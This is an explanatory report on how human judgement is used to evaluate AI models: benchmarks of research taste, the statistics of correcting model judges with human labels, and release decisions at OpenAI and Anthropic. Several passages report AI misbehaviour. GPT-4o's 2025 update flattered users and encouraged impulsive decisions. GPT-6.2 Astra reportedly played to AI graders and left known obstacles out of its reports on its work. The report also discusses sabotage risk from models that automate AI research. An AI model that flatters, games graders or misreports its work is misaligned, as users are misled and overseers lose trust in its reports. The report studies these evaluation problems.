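Scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour per label. Each researcher still spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, compared with the 50 minutes EuroExec's experts spent on each answer. A model that classified the recorded disagreements attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. More time could prevent many of those. But the model attributed 23% to different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% to different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should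 count.

### How close the models came

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' instructions and asked them to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means very little. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the luckiest would be right about 60% of the time on average, and their scores would be spread out about as much as the models' scores are. This comparison is rough because models make similar choices and some proposals recur. The results give no reason to prefer Fable 5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model that scored 56%.

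Splitting the pairs by type gives better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing:

| | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 76% | 82% |
| Fable 5, shown the questions | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, not shown the questions | 61% | 47% |

The 69% is well above chance and, given the margins of error, could equal the experts' 76%. It is also the most favourable figure available, since it comes from the best model, the easier type of pair and the better-performing prompt.

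When two proposals came from the same question, the models seem to have judged them by how well they answered it, although the instructions told judges to consider the proposals' merits instead. The models' stated reasons relied mainly on the question in 42% of these comparisons, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, but only to about 47%, which is roughly chance for a choice between two proposals.

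### Objections to the comparison

Unlike the models, the researchers discussed the proposals before settling on their scores. Before discussion, confident researchers who saw a gap of at least 2 points agreed with outsiders on only 59% of pairs from different questions. That is no better than Fable 5's score, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of pairs. A fair summary is that models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague. Giving models more time to reason partly substitutes for discussion. It raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't consistently help the other models.

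The team's selection of proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had graded the candidates, and the team kept only those it rated highest. If other models grade similarly, this removed many of the differences they would have detected and left those that only people noticed. Models might have scored better on a set that included the rejected proposals.

A third objection is that the labels record the preferences of a small community. All ten researchers came through two organisations, and three of them supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including 38 from one person. When the team removed the four proposals that appeared most often, the experts' estimated agreement fell to 70% and Fable 5's score rose to 62%. Only 52 pairs remained, too few to establish that the experts were still ahead.

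Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was newer. The models' overall choices correlated with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the experts' labels hardly did (0.07 to 0.23). The experts' labels correlated better with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51), which had little to do with the models' own choices. A model that picked whichever proposal it rated as newer would probably have matched the experts more often.

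This suggests that part of the gap is a difference in priorities. It doesn't show whose priorities lead to better research.

### Scoring research taste by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models direct research themselves. It has eight problems in AI development, such as choosing a model's training data. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second model, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the score doesn't depend on the first model's programming ability. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and the final score comes from hidden test data.

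The researchers also hired 24 experts who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant literature first. At least two experts then attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. When one of them never reaches the other's final score, the comparison uses the weaker one's final score.

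Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, at about one thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. In a comparison on seven of the problems, Fable 5.1 came next at 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have no lead. The baseline favours people because it uses the best human attempt, while each model's figure is an average of six attempts. But it rests on only a few experts per problem, and others might have done better.

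The multiplier also measures speed more than the quality of the final result. Among leading models, it has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

This makes it hard to argue that models lack research judgement altogether, but TasteVal and TASTE test different skills. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and a bad idea wastes only a few hours, after which the model can learn from the result and try something else. A judge of proposals has to decide once, before anyone has run an experiment, whether the problem is worth solving and whether the plan will work. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, measurable results, which much of safety research lacks. A model could be very good at TasteVal's task and poor at judging proposals.

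Carrying out the proposals would be the direct way to find out whether the models or the experts chose better in TASTE. The fellowship assigns two people to each project for four months, so completing all 50 proposals would take about 33 person-years of work. AI agents could do some of it faster, but someone would still have to judge how much the findings mattered.

Experts' opinions of proposals are not a safe substitute for results either. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models' ideas had an advantage in expert ratings, but the advantage narrowed once the ideas were carried out.

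### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

IdeaTaste uses a third standard, the work that a field goes on to publish. Zhong and colleagues gave models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. This tests how well a model proposes research rather than how well it judges it, but choosing what to propose also takes judgement.

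Papers in the same field often address the same problem but seldom take the same approach, so the researchers used how well the 2026 papers matched one another as the human baseline. The models reached about 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They identified the problems people were working on much more often than people's approaches to them. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

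A measure of this kind favors proposals that follow the crowd and counts an excellent idea that nobody pursued as a miss. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the unmatched proposals did not contain many overlooked good ideas. The papers had an advantage because their ideas had already worked well enough to publish, and the reviewers may share their field's habits.

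Scores on this measure also don't track general ability. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, covered 4.3% of the human ideas in machine learning systems when told only which field to work in, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, covered 1.4%. The human level was 13.6%. At least four of the six models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest models might do better.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) compares how experts and a model judge rank literature reviews. The experts ranked human-written drafts first, but the model judge did not. The judge was moderately good at assessing how well a draft covered the literature. Coverage is easier to check because a judge can compare the draft with a list of relevant papers. Whether the draft makes sense of those papers is closer to what the TASTE researchers argued about.

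### Cultural nuance

One community's preferences are a weak standard for judging research, because a project can succeed even if nobody liked the proposal. But they are the standard for manners, because whether a note to a neighbour is friendly depends on how people who live there would take it.

Suppose the neighbour lives in Cairo. Arabic speakers generally use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing and a regional dialect for conversation. A note in the standard language could be faultless but sound impersonal. One in Egyptian dialect might sound warmer, but too familiar if the neighbour is much older. A judge trained mostly on formal text may score the first note higher for its grammar. To find out which note is more appropriate, an evaluator has to ask people who live with these conventions, and even a linguist from Morocco may not know Cairo's well enough.

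Several studies have compared model judges with native speakers. Hada and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's scores with about 20,000 human judgements in eight languages and found that GPT-4 tended to score too generously. They advised particular caution in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script. Watts and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human judgements in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA*. Model judges agreed with people fairly well when choosing the better of two answers, but less well when scoring one answer at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia. The judges in these studies are now obsolete, and newer ones have probably improved most in the languages with the most training text.

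Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave consistent verdicts across 25 languages. Chance-corrected agreement averaged only about 0.3 and was lowest in languages with little training data. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent.

A judge should be consistent across languages when it assesses a sum or a medical fact, which is as true in Odia as in English, but it should not have to be consistent about tone. If it gave the same verdict on a blunt note in every language, it would pass a consistency test by applying one culture's manners everywhere. Translating English labels would repeat this mistake, so each community needs labels from its own members.

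## Why a model judge saves few human labels at the frontier

If every community and every profession has to supply its own labels, evaluators need to learn more from each label. A natural compromise is to have a model judge every item, have people label a sample, and use the sample to correct the judge. This works, but it saves fewer labels than evaluators might expect given the judge's low price, especially when the model under test is among the best available.

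### Correcting the judge with a sample

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and a judge passes 78% of the answers. People then label a random 200 of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Person fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

In this sample the judge passes 80% of the answers and people pass 70%, so the judge is too lenient by 10 points. Taking 10 points off its overall 78% gives 68%. Written out, the calculation is

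estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (human − judge) over the sampled items

Statisticians call this the prediction-powered estimator. Because the sample is random, the second term correctly measures the judge's error on average. The full estimate is therefore also correct on average, however biased the judge is.

The human labels alone would have given 70%. The estimate is lower because the judge passed 80% of the sample but only 78% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest. A poor judge's hint deserves less trust, so evaluators give it a weight, λ:

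estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average in the sample)

This is the same estimator as before when λ is 1, and it leaves out the judge when λ is 0. The best λ here is about 0.56, which gives 68.9%.

Skipping the correction is risky. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested both approaches on data from the WMT translation contests. Ranges calculated from one model judge alone should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but they contained it about 30% of the time. With the correction, the ranges contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

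### How many labels this saves

When the judge has scored far more items than people have, its overall average is almost exact. The uncertainty then comes from the *n* sampled items, and the variance of the estimate is

(Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, judge) + λ² Var(judge)) / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge), where it equals Var(human) × (1 − *r*²) / *n*. Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores on individual items. Without the judge, the same precision would require *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels, so the share of labels saved is *r*². *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) also derives this result.

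| Correlation, *r* | What one human label is worth | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |

In the example, *r* is 0.49, so the 200 human labels combined with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 260 human labels would alone. That gain is modest, even though the judge agreed with people 80% of the time. A judge can agree with people more often than that and still save no labels. If people pass 95% of a model's answers, a judge that passes 95% of them at random will agree with people 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts will have zero correlation with theirs.

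In 2018, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang) used an equivalent estimator with automatic scores for summaries and answers to questions, and cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%. Newer judges don't always do much better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of the human votes in a set of Arena comparisons. If each side wins half the votes and the judge errs equally often in both directions, *r* is 2 × 0.683 − 1, or 0.37, and the judge makes 100 human votes worth about 116. On the same assumptions, and ignoring ties, GDPval's judge would make 100 expert comparisons worth only about 111, although it agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with one another.

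Even these savings depend on having plenty of unlabelled items. If the judge scores only as many extra items as people have labelled, a correlation of 0.7 makes each human label worth 1.3 labels instead of 2.0. Arena has plenty of prompts, but a test like EuroExec has few tasks because an expert has to write each one.

To compare two models, the judge has to predict how people's scores for the two outputs differ. Gao and colleagues show that *r* is then the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. They also found that having people score both systems on the same passages saves labels without a judge. Across six sets of translations, using different passages for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average, so using the same passages saves roughly 14% to 64% of the labels.

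### The limit of two

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can save only a limited share of human labels when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. Suppose each output either passes or fails, a share *b* truly pass, and the judge is right on a share *a*. If *a* is at least 0.5 but no greater than *b*, then *r*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many items it scores.

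Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 10 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and, mistakenly, 10 right ones. Then *r*² is 0.44, and a human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels without it. It follows from Dorner and colleagues' formulas that a label can be worth at most 2*b* under these conditions, where *b* is the model's accuracy, so its worth approaches 2 only as the model approaches perfection.

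In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method has lower variance than the weighted estimator. With pass-or-fail scores, three numbers fully describe the model's and judge's scores: the model's pass rate, how often the judge recognises a good output, and how often it recognises a bad one. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate of the pass rate can have, and the weighted estimator reaches it. The researchers then search all combinations of the three numbers that the assumption allows and find that *r*² never exceeds 0.5.

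Most judges will fall short of the limit because they share some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a judge marks a test of 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks A's 5 extra right answers as wrong and accepts the 15 answers that both got wrong, so A scores 95. B scores only 90 by the same reasoning, although it is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a model gets everything right that the judge does, and more, each human label in such a test is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

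On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the researchers used leading models' answers as the answer key. A human label used with a model judge was worth less than two labels without one, and often much less, except when the judges marked Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, some values came close to two but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering test, the values stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

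These models are now obsolete, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. The MMLU result is also of limited use, because judging can't be easier than answering when the judge has to answer each question itself. MT-Bench is a better test of whether judging is easier, because GPT-4 was judging answers there, mostly from weaker models. The savings still stayed below a factor of two.

The theorem covers pass-or-fail verdicts, but a judge can also report its confidence as a probability. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for the prediction-powered estimator with such judges, using a corresponding definition of accuracy. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities on MMLU, each human label was worth more than with pass-or-fail verdicts, but still less than two labels used without a judge when the model being judged was the stronger Claude 3.5. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tested probabilities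 on a related problem, estimating statistical relationships from labelled text. Compared with correcting plain verdicts, using probabilities saved about 6% to 12% of the human labels on two datasets and from almost nothing to 6% on a third.

Halving the number of human labels saves money when experts charge by the hour, but if the gap between two models is about 30% narrower, detecting it takes about twice as many labels, which cancels the saving.

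### When the judge knows more than the model

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model could make one human label as informative as up to 4 labels used without a judge. A judge with a tenth as many errors could raise that to 20.

A reference answer can give the judge this advantage. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, judges that had the correct answers marked very hard exam questions with 96.5% accuracy. If such a judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers, each human label used with it is worth 7.4 labels used without it when the model under test gets half the questions right. When the model gets 95% right, each label is worth only 2.2, because the judge wrongly rejects about 3% of all answers while only 5% are actually wrong. To keep saving as many labels, a judge therefore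 has to improve as models do, even on a fixed test.

Reusing an answer key or an expert's rubric on later models saves more human labels than the statistical correction does, provided the key or rubric covers what matters. Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench's rubrics often didn't. Measuring how often a rubric misses something requires new labels from physicians who also consider what the rubric leaves out.

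Tools can also help. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) classifies judges that use explicit checks to reach a verdict instead of relying only on the material in the prompt. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a model with a search engine checked facts more accurately than individual raters did, and using those raters to correct it would have replaced some of its errors with theirs. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to people too. If crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are judging, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

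Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. A proof in Lean is the extreme case, since a computer can check it without being able to find it. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes how Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions a small verifier could evaluate. But finding one wrong dose among twelve medical claims may take as much knowledge as writing the answer.

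Finally, the judge may be a stronger model than the one it evaluates. This is useful to a company that wants to know whether a cheap model is good enough for its customers, but it can't help with the strongest model, which has no stronger judge.

### What accuracy means for matters of taste

For a short story, accuracy can only mean how often the judge predicts what a reader will say. This makes the theorem's condition a poor guide to how many labels the judge saves. In a comparison of two close models, *b* is one model's win rate, about 50%. A judge that predicts 68% of votes is more "accurate" than that, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the savings are still small because readers disagree with each other.

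Chaganty and colleagues calculated how this disagreement limits the number of labels a judge can save. Rater error limits *r*, the correlation between the judge's scores and human labels, even if the judge is perfect. If *R*₁ is the reliability of a single rater, *r*² can be at most *R*₁, so one label used with the judge is worth at most 1/(1 − *R*₁) labels used without it.

| Human judgement | Reliability of one rater | Most that one label can be worth |
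|---|---|---|
| EuroExec, rubric score | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| EuroExec, checklist | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| News summaries, coherence | 0.56 | 2.3 |

These reliabilities are for the pooled outputs of several models or programs. A single model's outputs probably vary less in quality, which would lower the limits further. For pairwise comparisons, the limit follows from how often two raters agree. If they agree 70.8% of the time, as GDPval's experts did, the judge can make each human label worth at most about 1.7 labels, even if it predicts exactly what share of experts would choose each output.

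Asking annotators a better question can raise the limit. Chaganty and colleagues had crowdworkers correct summaries instead of rating them, and measured how much they changed. The variance between raters fell to about a third of what it was with ratings, but each correction cost about $0.40, compared with about $0.15 for a rating.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how closely 32 judges could reproduce the spread of people's answers on three sets of short texts with many human labels per item. The whole panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only 2.4 to 4.0, because the judges tend to make the same errors. The panel may still be good value if it costs only a few cents.

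### Choosing which items people label

So far the sample has been random, which wastes some of the raters' time. If two systems translate a sentence almost identically, a rater's scores for the translations help little in determining which system is better. Evaluators can instead pick the items whose labels are likely to matter most.

*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) compares ways of choosing which items people evaluate, some of which use automatic scores to find informative items. On WMT's translation data, the selected items gave the same ranking of systems as random ones with 70% as many human annotations. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) selects the questions whose answers would reveal most about which model is best, and *Metric Match* (2026) selects the texts that people should label to check a judge.

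The benefit depends on being able to predict which items the judge will get wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes rules for deciding which items to send to an expensive rater. How well these rules work depends on the cheap rater's overall error, the variation in the expensive rater's scores, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread across items. If the judge is equally unreliable on every item, choosing which ones to send to human raters helps little.

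Choosing which items people label can also bias the estimate. Suppose people label half of the items on which the judge has low confidence and one in twenty of the rest. Each label from the second group must then count ten times as much as one from the first, or the estimate will give too much weight to the low-confidence items. If people label none of the high-confidence items, weighting cannot correct for the judge's mistakes on them.

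Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that in October 2026 the true rank of the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. They combined selection, weighting and a judge in a simulation of Arena in which ten models competed for 10,000 votes, and counted how often the votes were enough to establish which model was best.

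| Method | Trials that correctly established the best model |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, votes only | 38% |
| Pairs chosen to settle first place, votes only | 52% |
| Chosen pairs, votes and judge | 74% |

In a separate test that estimated all ten ratings, using the judge narrowed the margins of error by 19%. Matching that precision without the judge would have taken about one and a half times as many votes, so the gain is within the twofold limit. Methods that didn't weight the votes to account for each pair's frequency often gave margins of error that were far too narrow.

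The "votes" came from another model, which scored the two answers and chose the higher-scoring one, or declared a tie if the scores were close. Its verdict on the same pair of answers was always the same, whereas real visitors' votes would vary, so the judge would probably contribute less on Arena itself. Sargent and colleagues also prove that an imperfect judge can't completely replace the votes. If the share of votes going to a pair of models falls towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate loses its usual precision, however good the judge is.

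Larger savings are possible in routine work. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that a model reduced human labelling by 27%, 52% and 85% for three kinds of problem video. The model applied content rules, and for some of them it could consult earlier decisions. The release of a better language model doesn't make those videos harder to label, but using a judge to evaluate that new model takes new human labels, because the judge's bias can differ from one model to the next and has to be estimated again.

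## Human judgement in the decision to release a model

Developers most need new human labels when a model is almost ready, which is when they have the least time to collect them. Yet they still rely on people's impressions to answer some of the most important questions, such as whether a model behaves well in conversation or could do a researcher's job.

### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of check that the company ran before it updated ChatGPT:

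| Check | What happens | People needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The model answers prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Few, once the tests exist | Little |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | A few experts | A lot for each expert |
| Safety evaluations | Tests cover harmful requests and high-stakes topics such as suicide. For the most capable models, specialists also try to provoke dangerous behaviour | Few for the tests, specialists for the rest | Days or weeks for the specialists |
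| A/B test | A small number of users get the new version | Many users | Long enough to collect their reactions |

Staff at OpenAI informally call the hands-on testing "vibe checks". The testers know the company's written principles for how its models should behave, but they also rely on taste. Their job is to catch what the other checks miss. An A/B test shows whether users like a version, but not why. An offline test, like a rubric, covers only expected faults, while someone talking freely with the model can notice others.

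In early 2025, a bad result on the main safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users, could block a launch. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released several major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

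The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not asked the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

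The A/B test and the expert testing both recorded human judgements. Many users gave quick reactions to single answers, while a few experts spent a long time with the model. The users' verdict was much more precise. If 100,000 people choose between two versions, the share preferring the new one has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But people often like agreeable answers, so their preferences couldn't show whether the model had become too agreeable.

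The users' approval may even have been a reason to take the testers more seriously. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 updates, 100 of which make a model too flattering. Testers say that something feels off about 60 of those 100 and about 180 of the other 900, so an update that worries them has a 60/240, or 25%, chance of being too flattering. Suppose also that users like 90% of the flattering updates and 60% of the others. Among the updates that worried the testers, users then like 54 flattering ones and 108 others, so an update that worries testers but pleases users has a 54/162, or 33%, chance of being too flattering.

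These numbers are invented, but the chance rises whenever users are more likely to approve of a flattering update than of a sound one. But blocking every update that worried the testers would stop 180 sound updates to catch 60 bad ones. A better response is to find out what the testers noticed. For example, OpenAI could have had simulated users insist on false claims and counted how often the model gave in, as Naveed and Fain later did. Such a test takes far less time than training a new version.

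OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other offline and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
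- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it allows a few experts to overrule a favourable number. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, or how strongly, so the people who want to launch still have a lot of discretion.

### The mixed reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes them as "a new standard for professional work", and many of the scores support that description. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost per task, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. But Astra came second to Fable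 5.2 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, and it only matched its predecessor on the company's coding index.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that many people with early access complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before the work was done and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One tester spent days having the model improve a coding project, which reportedly ended up performing worse than before. Others praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed, for unconventional solutions and for its 3D designs. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 describes the first developers' reviews as sharply divided, and according to its headline, its reviewer found the criticism a little unfair after trying the model.

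OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, which he believes some reviewers missed. That is plausible, and it shows how quickly a human judgement can go out of date. But the missed changes probably don't explain most of the complaints. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of reactions published ten days after launch, still found them mostly negative, and by then people were using the released version.

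Some users may also have been giving the model the wrong instructions. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI advises users to reconsider prompts asking it to be concise. A prompt written for an older model might therefore produce a summary too short to understand, but such prompts wouldn't explain the loops or the unfinished work.

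None of this evidence comes from a proper survey. Keverenge describes recurring complaints without counting them, and people who post about a model online may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A comparison with the previous version is still suggestive. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, praised the earlier model for answering in plain English and understanding what he wanted. Testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra's summaries were hard to understand, and Mowshowitz thinks it is bad at working out what users want, although it can solve extremely hard problems.

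The scores and the complaints could both be accurate. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and a defined end point, whereas someone managing a project for several days gives vague instructions and changes them. Mowshowitz also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Training a model on a judge's scores carries a known risk of this, although his impression doesn't establish how OpenAI trained Astra.

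One of OpenAI's own tests was consistent with the complaints. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A user who reads such a report may think the task is complete and discover the problem only later. A rater who sees only the report would probably score it too highly.

OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and that upcoming releases would prioritize it. Sottiaux said much the same about creative taste and ease of use. Astra was still OpenAI's latest flagship model on 2 December, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

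OpenAI overlooked a fault in GPT-4o that its metrics didn't measure. It seems to have released Astra knowing that the model was awkward to use, because it thought the other improvements were worth having. That can be reasonable, since customers can keep using another model, and a model that is unpleasant to work with may still solve a difficult problem. But in 2025 OpenAI promised to treat unreliability as a possible reason to block a launch, and its public statements don't explain why it thought these problems were minor enough to accept.

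### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Human judgement can also decide whether a model is too capable to release without stronger protections. In February 2026 Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of one of its entry-level remote researchers. Anthropic's safety policy at the time required stricter safeguards for a model with that ability, because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development beyond what people can control.

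Anthropic had planned to rule this out with benchmarks, which would have been easy if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain thresholds. But the model had roughly reached them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public account of the model's abilities and safety tests. Most of the tests were saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do the job, even with the improvements to its tools that were likely soon.

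METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It called an objection "significant" if the objection created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

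| METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%" | Significant |
| People may be bad at judging how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic didn't show that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor |
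| The title and wording presented the survey as a way to rule the ability out | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

The first objection is the most serious. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, every one of them would have chosen the lowest option. Anthropic could then have reported the same result, although a 40% chance would be alarming. Surveying 1,600 people with the same answer options wouldn't have helped. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

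The follow-up looks more serious than "minor", because it changed the result. Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too, but Anthropic didn't ask them, so the follow-up could catch false alarms but not falsely reassuring answers. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

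One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that person as a "no", which METR called a significant problem in its original review. METR dropped the objection in its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account.

Surveying staff is reasonable because they know what an entry-level researcher does and have used the model on real work. But they have an interest in the release, and they had read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the ability out. METR doubts their accuracy because of its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers. A direct test would compare the model with several new employees on the same projects for a few months, but Anthropic would probably have a newer model by the time it finished.

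METR was convinced by other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack, after months of public use, of any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR began its official review on 6 March, about a month after the release, and delivered it on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

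METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and no passages were removed. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

### What Anthropic did with later models

Anthropic had already promised to rely less on such surveys. It would write a report on the risk of sabotage by every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, even if it thought the model was below the research threshold at which its policy required one. Anthropic would then not have to decide exactly how capable the model is. People still have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but a mistake about the threshold does less harm.

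By April 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still includes a staff survey, but also gives examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers, a measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and results from outside testers. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview was below the threshold.

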